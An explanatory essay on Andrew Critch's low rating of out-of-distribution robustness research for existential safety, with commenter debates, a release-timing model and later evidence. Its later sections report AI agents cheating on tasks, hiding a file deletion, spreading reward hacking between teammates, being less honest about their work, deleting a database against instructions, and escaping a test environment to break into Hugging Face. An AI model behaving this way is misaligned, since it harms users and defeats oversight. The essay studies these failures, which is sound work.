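# Andrew Critch's assessment of out-of-distribution robustness research for existential safety

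## What did Critch say about out-of-distribution robustness, and what do his scores measure?

A machine-learning system learns from examples and works best on new cases that resemble them. Suppose a phone app that names garden plants is trained on photographs from June and July, and is nearly always right when tested on other photographs from those months. If someone uses it on a bare twig in November, it may give the wrong name just as confidently. *Distribution shift* is the researchers' term for a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Out-of-distribution robustness* is the ability to keep behaving acceptably under distribution shift.

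People usually count research on out-of-distribution robustness as AI safety because failures can kill people, for example when a self-driving car drives in unfamiliar weather. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered the narrower question of whether this research helps prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad. He thought it helped very little, and gave it 1 out of 10.

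Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley and has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His scores appeared in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which he posted on 19 November to the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He wrote it for students and researchers considering changing fields to work on extinction risk. His views came out of two years' work on a much longer report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) went through 29 research directions but declined to argue for any order of priority among them. The post does give an order, which Critch said explicitly was his alone.

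### The scores

Critch rated ten areas in which groups were already working and publishing. The first was out-of-distribution robustness (OODR). He described it as research on avoiding the risks that arise when a system's surroundings change significantly, for instance between training and testing, or between controlled and uncontrolled deployment.

Critch gave each area three kinds of score. The *helpfulness score* rates how much the likely uses of an area's results would help existential safety, his term for preventing AI from posing risks comparable to or greater than human extinction in moral significance. He did not assume that only people with good intentions would use the results, so an area can lose points for how an advertising company would use them. The *educational value score* rates how much a researcher who cares about existential safety gains by learning the area. The *neglect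 score* rates how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs, so an area can attract funding and excitement and still count as neglected. He gave this score for 2015 and 2020, and forecast it for 2030.

Here are six of the ten rows, each score out of 10:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
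| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

(Preference learning means inferring what people want in a form that can guide a machine. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of decision-makers. Interpretability aims to make a system's reasoning legible to humans, and accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do.)

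Robustness ties with preference learning for the lowest helpfulness score. Critch called all these scores "entirely subjective" and gave no formula for them, so it's hardly worth arguing about whether robustness deserved a 1 or a 2. But the gap between 1 and 8 is worth discussing, because it depends on arguments that readers can check.

It is also somewhat unclear what a low score means. In a review beneath the post, a reader called Raemon complained that the table lumps together areas that do little for existential safety and areas that both help and harm it. Agent foundations, the case that surprised Raemon, has a score of 3, which combines a large benefit and a large harm. Critch writes that this work could be extremely helpful in the right hands but could also help someone build a powerful system hostile to human existence.

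Critch's score of 1 for out-of-distribution robustness seems to mean that the research contributes close to nothing on balance, not that its drawbacks cancel out a large benefit. He called contributions to it "not particularly helpful", and in a 2021 reply he added that he was not telling anyone to be afraid of the research and would oppose "censoring" it as a topic. He did think it had a drawback, which the next part explains.

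### Why helpfulness was so low

The first of Critch's two reasons is that companies will mostly use progress in robustness to deploy more AI sooner. He explained in the section on preference learning that faster rollout of powerful systems is worse because it leaves society less time to agree on treaties about their use. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected at once that reliability also affects how good the released product is.) Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, makes a related argument about alignment in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argues that a badly aligned system is hardly worth deploying, but the incentive to deploy a somewhat better one is huge because it does many useful things, even though it isn't trustworthy. He calls this the "ditch of danger". If robustness works the same way, partial progress could be worse than none, which is a stronger claim than Critch's.

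Critch's other reason is that people who work on robustness seldom reflect at length on the structure of society or on human values, which leaves the field "sort of collectively blind" to the consequences of what it helps to build. Christiano found that plausible, but asked which bad consequences Critch had in mind, and whether the point was about the value of the results or the value of spending time with the people who produce them. Critch did not address the question in his reply. It is a fair one, since a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs works equally well whoever invented it. The blindness would lower the helpfulness score only if it changed which methods the field produces. Critch may well have meant that, since he says the area would be more helpful if it paid more attention to the many-sided settings in which AI will operate.

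Critch's point about commercial incentives explains his neglect score and is separate from the two reasons. He argued that "myopic commercial incentives" push so hard for robustness that it has never been a neglected concept in the history of automation, since a technology company can't roll out AI products that break whenever conditions change. He made a partial exception for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), where robustness had been somewhat neglected, though less so in 2020 than in 2015.

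Critch's helpfulness and neglect scores measure different things. Rohin Shah ran them together in a draft summary of the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, writing that robustness and preference learning came lowest on helpfulness primarily because companies already had strong incentives to work on them. The post doesn't say that. Fairness got the same neglect score as robustness for 2020, 3 out of 10, but got 6 for helpfulness. An area can be in good technical shape and still, in Critch's view, do a lot of good. Incentives do bear indirectly on the helpfulness argument, since the companies that most want robustness are the most likely to use it. But refuting the claim about incentives would not show that the research helps.

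### What the low score takes for granted

Critch treats existential safety and alignment as different goals. He uses *alignment* to mean getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. He estimated that about half his motive for writing the post was worry that progress on alignment, usually for one person and one system at a time, would not be enough to keep humanity safe.

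A few months earlier, Critch and Krueger had argued that a method for safely handing tasks from one person to one powerful AI system could do harm if deployed before anyone understands how many people and many systems interact. Once such a system exists, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators will also have good commercial reasons to sell copies, and competitors will have good reasons to build their own. Soon many people and systems will be affecting one another, though nobody designed the systems with that in mind. Critch and Krueger compare this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came out of the interaction of competing firms' trading algorithms. Research on the simple case does still help researchers who study the complicated one.

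ARCHES leaves open whether institutions will manage AI successfully. It acknowledges the optimistic view that they might, since the world's governments signed up to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after the scientific discovery behind it. It concludes only that it would be wise to prepare. ARCHES also allows that solutions to present-day safety problems could improve existential safety later, provided that they generalize to more powerful systems. Critch's score of 1 out of 10 for robustness requires a more pessimistic view than the paper takes.

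In spring 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the main one, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to object. Eventually they use up the water, farmland and oxygen that people need. Competition drives the whole process, and it hardly matters which firm takes which step, so Critch doubts that fixing or shutting down any one system would stop it.

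In a comment on the 2020 post he put the "plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. A plurality is the largest share and need not be more than half. (In another comment he said that processes like the one in the story made up the *majority* of his probability for human extinction brought about by transformative AI. Those are slightly different quantities, so he isn't necessarily contradicting himself, but one shouldn't lean hard on either word.)

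If most of the danger lies there, a system that keeps working when conditions change is not much of a defense, and it might even compete better. But the problem with the companies in Critch's story sounds a lot like distribution shift, because they learned their objectives under one set of conditions and act on them under another. Critch writes that their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training tuned during the early days of the software boom, and that people eventually discover these objectives are at odds with human survival. (Researchers now use the term *goal misgeneralization* when a system stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.) Critch argues that competition would produce something like this outcome anyway, and he may be right, but robustness failures play a larger part in the story than his score suggests.

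Critch's remaining premise is that technical research does good mainly through *governance demands*, meaning social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction." Lawmakers find it hard to require what engineers call impossible. If the methods needed to meet a demand are ten years away, a company can dismiss the demand, whether or not it is being honest. Dismissing it is harder if the methods are one year away or already published. So a computer scientist can help by guessing which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and starting on the solutions now. Interpretability and accountability score well in the table largely because they would make it easier to hold developers and companies to account.

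Two commenters disagreed with this part for different reasons. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, audit the paper trail and keep a product off the market if it falls short. He argued that regulators could impose the same rules on AI companies tomorrow, with no new research. Shah accepted Critch's premise but drew the opposite conclusion about robustness. He wrote that most governance demands will amount to "make your system satisfy property P", where P is something vague like fairness. Engineers must then find a way to train for P and also make sure that P still holds outside the training conditions, which is a robustness problem.

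I think Shah's objection is the more damaging one, because it could hold even if all of Critch's premises were true.

### What he wanted instead

Critch named only one recent robustness paper as highly valuable to existential safety, and added that it wasn't really about out-of-distribution robustness. The paper is a four-page note by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). Dietterich observes that human organizations deploy all AI systems, and argues that where mistakes could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together have to be reliable.

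After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, other researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids that mostly avoid such accidents. They found five habits in these "high-reliability organizations". Staff assume there are failures they haven't seen yet, and study every near miss. They distrust simple explanations and bring in varied expertise. A small group constantly monitors what the system is actually doing. Teams rehearse improvising responses to surprises. Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

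Dietterich concludes that AI should support these habits, that it shouldn't be deployed where the surrounding organization can't achieve high reliability, and that it should monitor the organization itself for complacency or overconfidence. His example for the second lesson is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks an organization could tolerate that if people check every alarm carefully. But an American officer with the same software in a body camera would have no time to check an alarm during an armed confrontation, even if the software's error rate were the same.

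It is easy to see why Critch liked Dietterich's paper, though it is a short position paper with no experiments, and Critch noted in 2021 that Dietterich was not an advocate of existential safety concerns. Dietterich's first lesson calls for systems that monitor themselves and their environment for anomalies. Critch lists five papers as good introductions to robustness, and the four that deal directly with distribution shift are all about detecting unfamiliar inputs or mistaken outputs, which would be useful to the reliable organization Dietterich wanted.

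### What the area can teach

Critch's more favorable score is for educational value, 4 out of 10. He said that studying robustness helped him think about society as a whole, which keeps changing the conditions it then has to survive. He gives a more exact reason, involving some arithmetic, in a note to the section on agent foundations.

Critch asks the reader to imagine some AI-related operation happening a million times: a person delegates a task to an AI system, say, or a company deploys one in a new setting. Suppose that a single failure would be intolerable. To be just 55% sure that all million go safely, how safe does each one have to be? About 99.99994%, on average, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly e^(−0.6), or 0.55. (He has a companion example about accumulating harm, where the arithmetic slips. To keep the total from a million operations under 100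 units, each may contribute 0.0001 units, and he wrote 0.00001.)

Then he asks how anyone could know that an operation is that safe, given that it went well the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting and that the setting is changing. He didn't quantify the difficulty, but a rough calculation is possible. If an operation fails 3 times in 1,000, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials. So 1,000 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That limit is 5,000 times higher than the rate the million operations need, which is about 6 in 10 million. Showing that rate by testing alone would take about five million clean trials, five times the number of operations in question.

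All of that assumes that the trials resemble real use. If conditions change, even five million clean trials may not be enough without some reason to think that good behavior in the old setting will carry over to the new one. Critch calls this a special case of an OODR question. Christiano replied that it is basically the goal of the whole field, and that much of the expected harm from AI may come from behavior that people would have recognized as bad if it had appeared in training. He wondered whether Critch thought this was the easy part of the problem or thought that robustness research made no real progress on it, and remarked that the post contained little about either possibility.

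## Does more reliable AI only mean earlier deployment?

Critch's first reason for scoring robustness so low was that companies would mostly use it to deploy AI sooner. Suppose a company will sell a delivery robot as soon as it fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If a research advance lets the robot meet that standard in 2027 instead of 2029, it goes on sale two years earlier but is no more reliable at release than it would have been without the advance. In a comment under Critch's post, Paul Christiano guessed that Critch was assuming something like this *reliability threshold*, where a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level.

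Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release a product once its combined reliability and speed are good enough, an advance in reliability makes the released product more reliable, but somewhat slower, than it would otherwise have been. That is good only if the extra reliability serves a good purpose. Christiano's example was developers who want their systems to have socially desirable properties but can't yet achieve them robustly. He couldn't tell whether Critch rejected this view, or accepted it but thought the benefit was small compared with other risks.

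Critch argued in 2021 that reliability dominates real-world release decisions so strongly that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. He concluded that progress in robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He gave no examples of release decisions to support this. A shift of only "a bit" can't do much harm, and Critch did not oppose the research.

### How much of an improvement reaches the user?

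Neither man put the disagreement into symbols, but it's easy to do. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let R be a product's reliability, and let S combine everything else buyers care about (speed, price, the range of tasks it can do). The company releases the product when wR + S reaches a fixed level, where w is the weight the company puts on reliability. Each year R grows by r and S grows by s, so wR + S grows by wr + s.

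Now suppose a one-time research advance adds D to reliability. This raises the total by wD, an increase that would otherwise have taken wD/(wr + s) years, so the product is released that many years earlier. But it misses r points of ordinary reliability improvement for each of those years, or rwD/(wr + s) points altogether. Subtracting this loss from D, reliability on release day is higher by Ds/(wr + s).

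Here is what happens when r = 1 and D = 4:

| Weight on reliability (w) | Yearly growth in other qualities (s) | Release comes earlier by | Reliability at release is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 years | 1 |
| 9 | 30 | about 11 months | about 3.1 |
| Extremely large | 3 | almost 4 years | almost 0 |

Christiano's view resembles the first row and Critch's the last. The third row shows that a heavy weight on reliability isn't enough to make Critch right. The share of the advance that reaches users is s/(wr + s), which depends on how wr compares with s. If a product's other qualities are improving very fast, better reliability saves the company little time, and most of the advance reaches users. If they aren't improving at all, the company uses the whole advance to deploy earlier, however little it cares about reliability. AI products have become cheaper and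 more capable very quickly since 2020, which favors Christiano's view, but nobody has measured w.

The model also leaves out updates after release, which products usually get. If the company in the last row keeps updating its product, then from the original release date onward, users have a product four points more reliable than it would have been on the same date without the advance. But they also use it for almost four extra years before that date, starting at the minimum reliability level. Most people would accept that trade if the product's failures were small and recoverable, but it is a bad one if the early version can do something irreversible. Critch's reply was about "transformative tech", where that is a real possibility. A company may also use the improved reliability to move into riskier uses instead of making the old ones safer.

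### What if the threshold is too low?

A commenter, Nisan, questioned whether companies would wait for enough reliability before deploying. Nisan's two comments were about alignment research, which Critch also thought would speed up deployment. Nisan would have accepted Critch's view if any product that could pass a company's internal review without immediately provoking lawsuits would also be aligned enough not to end the world, but Nisan didn't think alignment was that easy.

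This is a good reason to worry about releases, but on its own it doesn't support the case for research. If the threshold is fixed and too low, better research only means that companies release an equally dangerous product sooner. Nisan's argument works only if research can also raise the threshold. Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques might do this by legitimizing a demand that companies stop selling products that do things "literally no one wants". This suggestion applies Critch's own account of how research does good to an area he thought unhelpful.

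Suppose that in the model reliability alone decides release, and that an advance worth four points leads regulators to raise the required level by two. With r = 1, the product comes out two years earlier instead of four, and it is two points more reliable. If regulators raise the level by five, the product comes out a year later than it would have without the advance, and it is five points more reliable. So even if Critch is right about how companies decide, his conclusion follows only if the required level stays roughly the same.

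(Nisan had another argument, which doesn't depend on release dates. Critch rates computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, at 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. Some of its tools may require a system that reliably does what one person wants. Engineers who could build that might go on to build one that helps two people draft a contract within a policy written by a third. A carelessly aligned system might not be good enough.)

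Krueger's "ditch of danger" is the stretch in which a system is useful enough to deploy but not yet trustworthy. It gives a reason to expect deployment thresholds to be too low. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a December 2023 talk, he traces the problem to who bears the risk. He imagines that he could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own chance of dying is only one in a million. Krueger wanted to say that he would turn the money down, but he expected that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly. How likely that is depends on the number of systems released. If the risks are independent, a thousand releases carry about a 0.1% chance of extinction, and a million carry about 63%.

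Whether an advance in reliability helps therefore depends on whether a system is already in use. Making an unused system more reliable can lead millions of people to adopt it, which adds danger, but the same improvement reduces the danger from a system that millions already use. The powerful systems that worried Critch in 2020 weren't on sale yet. By late 2026 companies were selling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by taking actions on a computer, so better reliability could no longer make those products deploy earlier. The argument still applies to their successors, which will be more capable and haven't been deployed yet.

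### What companies have done

Driverless cars come closest to the situation Critch describes. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from the state's freeways. The department found that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, although the order covered only California. By the company's count, it had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

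A freeway with a closed lane is a simple case of distribution shift. If Waymo's engineers make the cars better at handling it, the most direct effect will be to bring back freeway rides sooner, as Critch would predict. The cars kept running on city streets while freeway rides were suspended, so the reliability needed for deployment evidently depends on the use, even for one company and one kind of car.

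Reliability also matters beyond the level required for deployment. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, deploying them earlier probably prevents injuries. That doesn't contradict Critch, whose worry about speed concerned much more powerful systems. The freeway ban shows that a company with a good average record can still fail a regulator's test on a rare situation. The regulator also acted after release, so driverless car companies have to keep meeting the required level once their cars are on the road.

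Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which each one cheated. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example of cheating that Faisal gives, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

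If every company released its agents on reaching one common level of honesty, the products on sale should cluster near that level, but they don't. Either there is no common level, or it is so low that some companies far exceed it for other reasons, in which case their extra reliability did reach the user. Google's own models also vary considerably. Besides the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan found 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, in reports dated six days apart.

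This counts against a single threshold for the whole industry, but Critch's argument doesn't depend on one. Each company could have its own fixed threshold, or one for each use, and progress would still make every release earlier. Cheating is also only one kind of unreliability. A company might be strict about wrong answers or crashes but pay little attention to cheating, and Gray Swan's scores can't show which of these decided a release. To test Critch's claim properly, one would need to know what a particular company required before releasing successive products for the same use, and whether it raised that requirement after an unexpected advance.

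Companies can apply a threshold only to the reliability they measure, which may differ from reliability in use, a problem neither Critch nor Christiano discussed in their exchange. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the rest. A company that tested its agents one at a time could honestly believe they had passed its threshold, and then sell them to a customer who runs them in teams. Research that exposed this gap would make the company wait longer, and research that closed it would give the customer a better product with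 the same test score. Neither effect fits the idea that robustness research mostly leads to earlier deployment.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for Critch's view from an AI developer. The model was due out in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

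In the model's terms, S had gone up and R had gone down. If OpenAI had simply added the two with a modest weight on reliability, the extra capability might have been enough to justify deployment. Instead, it held the AI system back, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company describing what sounds very much like a reliability threshold.

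Still, it matters whether that bar is fixed. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model and also said it wasn't reliable enough, which could be two different standards. If OpenAI requires each model to be at least as well behaved as the last, every improvement raises the minimum for the next release, and the benefit of research lasts. If it has a fixed standard that the previous model happened to meet, Critch's account fits better. One decision can't settle which standard OpenAI uses, and Zeff describes this decision as rare. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the company fixed the particular faults it had found.

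The company also chose the standard itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that sets its own standard can lower it without anyone else's agreement, for instance if a competitor gets ahead. Under the freeway ban, by contrast, Waymo can't simply decide that its cars are good enough.

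AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes an incident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents that behaved reliably during testing would not have broken in, regardless of when they were released. Critch's argument about deployment covers less of the danger as companies make more use of powerful models internally before selling them.

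### Faster progress as well as earlier products

By 2024 Critch was making the broader claim that advances in AI safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time until people build much more powerful AI. Earlier product releases are one reason. Another is that when researchers find a better way to make AI do what people want, companies almost immediately use it in tools for their own developers, who then build the next system faster. A coding assistant that faithfully obeys its user will help that user build something unsafe. In the model, an advance therefore adds to reliability once and then makes both R and S grow faster.

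Yet Critch had also become less willing to say that faster is worse. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public, because it helped people understand what was happening. He also said that reaching powerful AI sooner might be safer if waiting would let a large stock of computing hardware build up, which a new system could then suddenly exploit. Krueger gives that last argument little weight. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* he points out that people in an organization take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do, while an AI system might take milliseconds. He expects companies to gain far more speed when they stop waiting for people than they would from spare hardware. If Krueger is wrong, though, earlier deployment might sometimes count in favor of robustness research.

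A commenter replied to Critch that work on obedience could still help in expectation, even if it accelerates AI. Whether it does depends on which danger is larger. As an invented example, suppose an advance cuts the chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers intended from 20% to 15%, but the faster pace raises the chance of catastrophe from other causes from 5% to 7%. If the two can't happen together, the total falls from 25% to 22%, so the advance helps. Someone who starts with 5% for the first danger and 20% for the second might expect the same research to cut the first to 4% and raise the second to 22%, which would increase the total to 26%. Critch is closer to the second person, since he puts the largest share of his probability of catastrophe on failures other than individual systems being misaligned.

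## Will industry do this research anyway?

Critch argues that commercial pressure keeps robustness from ever being neglected. If a warehouse robot stops working whenever someone rearranges the shelves, the buyer will return it, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to fix the problem before selling it.

Critch gave no figures for funding, researchers or papers to support this. His exception for reinforcement learning is also slightly awkward for his argument. He thought that area was catching up partly because AI safety had taken off as a field. If so, concern about safety, as well as sales, helped fill a gap that companies had left.

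### Which problems do companies have a reason to solve?

Critch discussed this question on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast in September 2020, two months before the post. He expected commercial incentives to be enough to align one AI system with one user, because nobody wants an assistant that ignores instructions. He didn't expect those incentives to make many such systems safe together when the systems work for competing owners. He thought existential risk was most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that neighbors breathe.

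In the post's table, Critch classes robustness as a problem about a single AI system, the kind he expects companies to handle. But a system's operating conditions include other AI systems. When the agents in Vaid's experiments picked up cheating from their teammates, that was both a robustness failure and a multi-system failure. Critch predicts that industry will fix robustness failures and neglect multi-system ones, so it is unclear from his argument whether industry would fix a failure that is both.

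Rohin Shah added his opinion below the draft summary that conflated Critch's helpfulness and neglect scores. He understood Critch to believe that incentives for robustness and preference learning were strong enough that people mostly needn't worry about them, and that governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking, and was much more optimistic than Critch about how well society would govern AI by default.

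Shah thought they might still agree about the incentives. He had put the risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment (AI that isn't trying to do what people want) at 10% if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future. He went no higher mainly because strong incentives already existed. This is a personal estimate about a problem wider than robustness, but it illustrates how much risk strong incentives can leave. If the failure would kill everyone, research that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation.

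### What companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development into one category each. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten (13%) were about robustness, meaning better worst-case performance even on anomalous inputs, which averages about one paper per company every nine months. By comparison, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal computations mean.

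Few papers have been published, but companies may do much more research than they publish. They have reason to keep a method from competitors if it makes their products work better, and Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing some defenses would help attackers get around them. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what companies stood to gain from each kind of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They named three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect these incentives to grow much: multi-agent safety (no papers), safety by design (two), and building small misaligned models to study them (one). The list includes multi-agent safety but not robustness, as Critch's view of incentives would predict.

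Interest in robustness has also grown since 2020, at least if robustness is defined broadly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and found that robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18% of the total in 2020 to 60% in 2025. It links the rise to the deployment of chat models, which led to more work on safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This is roughly the process Critch described, in which products create demand for research. But *Whose Safety?* doesn't give a separate figure for robustness, and defenses against deliberate attacks may do little to help a model handle ordinary changes in conditions. The 2020 figure is also uncertain. The paper warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and its percentages for 2020 are consistent with a total of only 34, including six on these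 topics.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that safe reinforcement learning was one of the most prominent themes. Domain adaptation, which means getting a system trained in one setting to work in another, was also prominent. The review identified themes by how often words appeared in titles and abstracts, so this is evidence of interest, while Critch's neglect scores are about progress.

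Companies' published research has a gap where Critch's argument would least predict one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. That was a fifth of all corporate papers on generative AI, compared with a seventh at universities. But the companies concentrated on alignment and testing. They had consistently given low priority to risks after deployment, when conditions change most, and work on the reliability of AI agents was "notably absent" even though agent products were booming.

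### Does reliability come with capability?

Companies could also make AI more robust without researching robustness, if it improved along with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty, rise with general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of ability into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

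Knowledge of everyday ethics was correlated with capability (82%), as was the ability to avoid common misconceptions (81%), so a company that cared only about capability would have improved both anyway. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell as capability rose (−67%). The models tested are now old and the correlations may have changed, but these results are a reason to doubt that every kind of good behavior improves with capability.

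Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested reliability more directly. They studied 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed details such as the names and order of data fields. To score robustness, they divided a model's accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

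Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones, and the three companies' models were about equally reliable. These results seem to count against the idea that industry will take care of the problem, but the scores for handling broken tools and rearranged data, which come closer to measuring distribution shift than most of the others, give Critch more support. Most models coped with those changes almost as well as with normal conditions, so the scores had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Many models still did worse when someone reworded the instructions, which is surprising because customers all phrase things differently.

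The models did worst on consistency. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds on four. A model can therefore lose points by going from always failing to usually succeeding. A low score means that a customer can't count on getting the same result tomorrow, but it doesn't always mean that the customer is worse off.

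The models' confidence also remained a poor guide to when they were wrong. Their calibration improved, which means that answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. On the general-assistant tasks, the models' confidence hadn't become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse.

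A third of the overall score is a *Brier score*, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). This score can rise with accuracy even when calibration doesn't improve. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and its confidence is always 50%, but 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time and its confidence is always 90%. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy across chat models on a multiple-choice test. The relationship may be weaker for agents judging their own work, but some of the small improvement in reliability could be due to better accuracy.

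### Failures that customers don't report

Customers do buy products that break if they can catch the mistakes, contrary to an assumption in Critch's argument. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer checks the output before it takes effect. They also cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's live database against instructions. Customers do mind such failures, and unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. Companies are therefore under pressure to fix failures that people can see, but it is unclear whether they will fix the rest.

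If a fault occurs once in a million tasks, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it that year, and won't change suppliers because of it. The supplier might see 1,000 cases among a billion tasks, but only if it looks for them, and it has little reason to look if each case costs it nothing. Ordinary testing won't find the fault either. Five runs of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 runs, and even a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has about an 88% chance of never appearing in them. The newest models broke the rules much less often on those tasks, and severe violations were rare. That is a real improvement, but we can't infer much from it about disasters that are rarer still.

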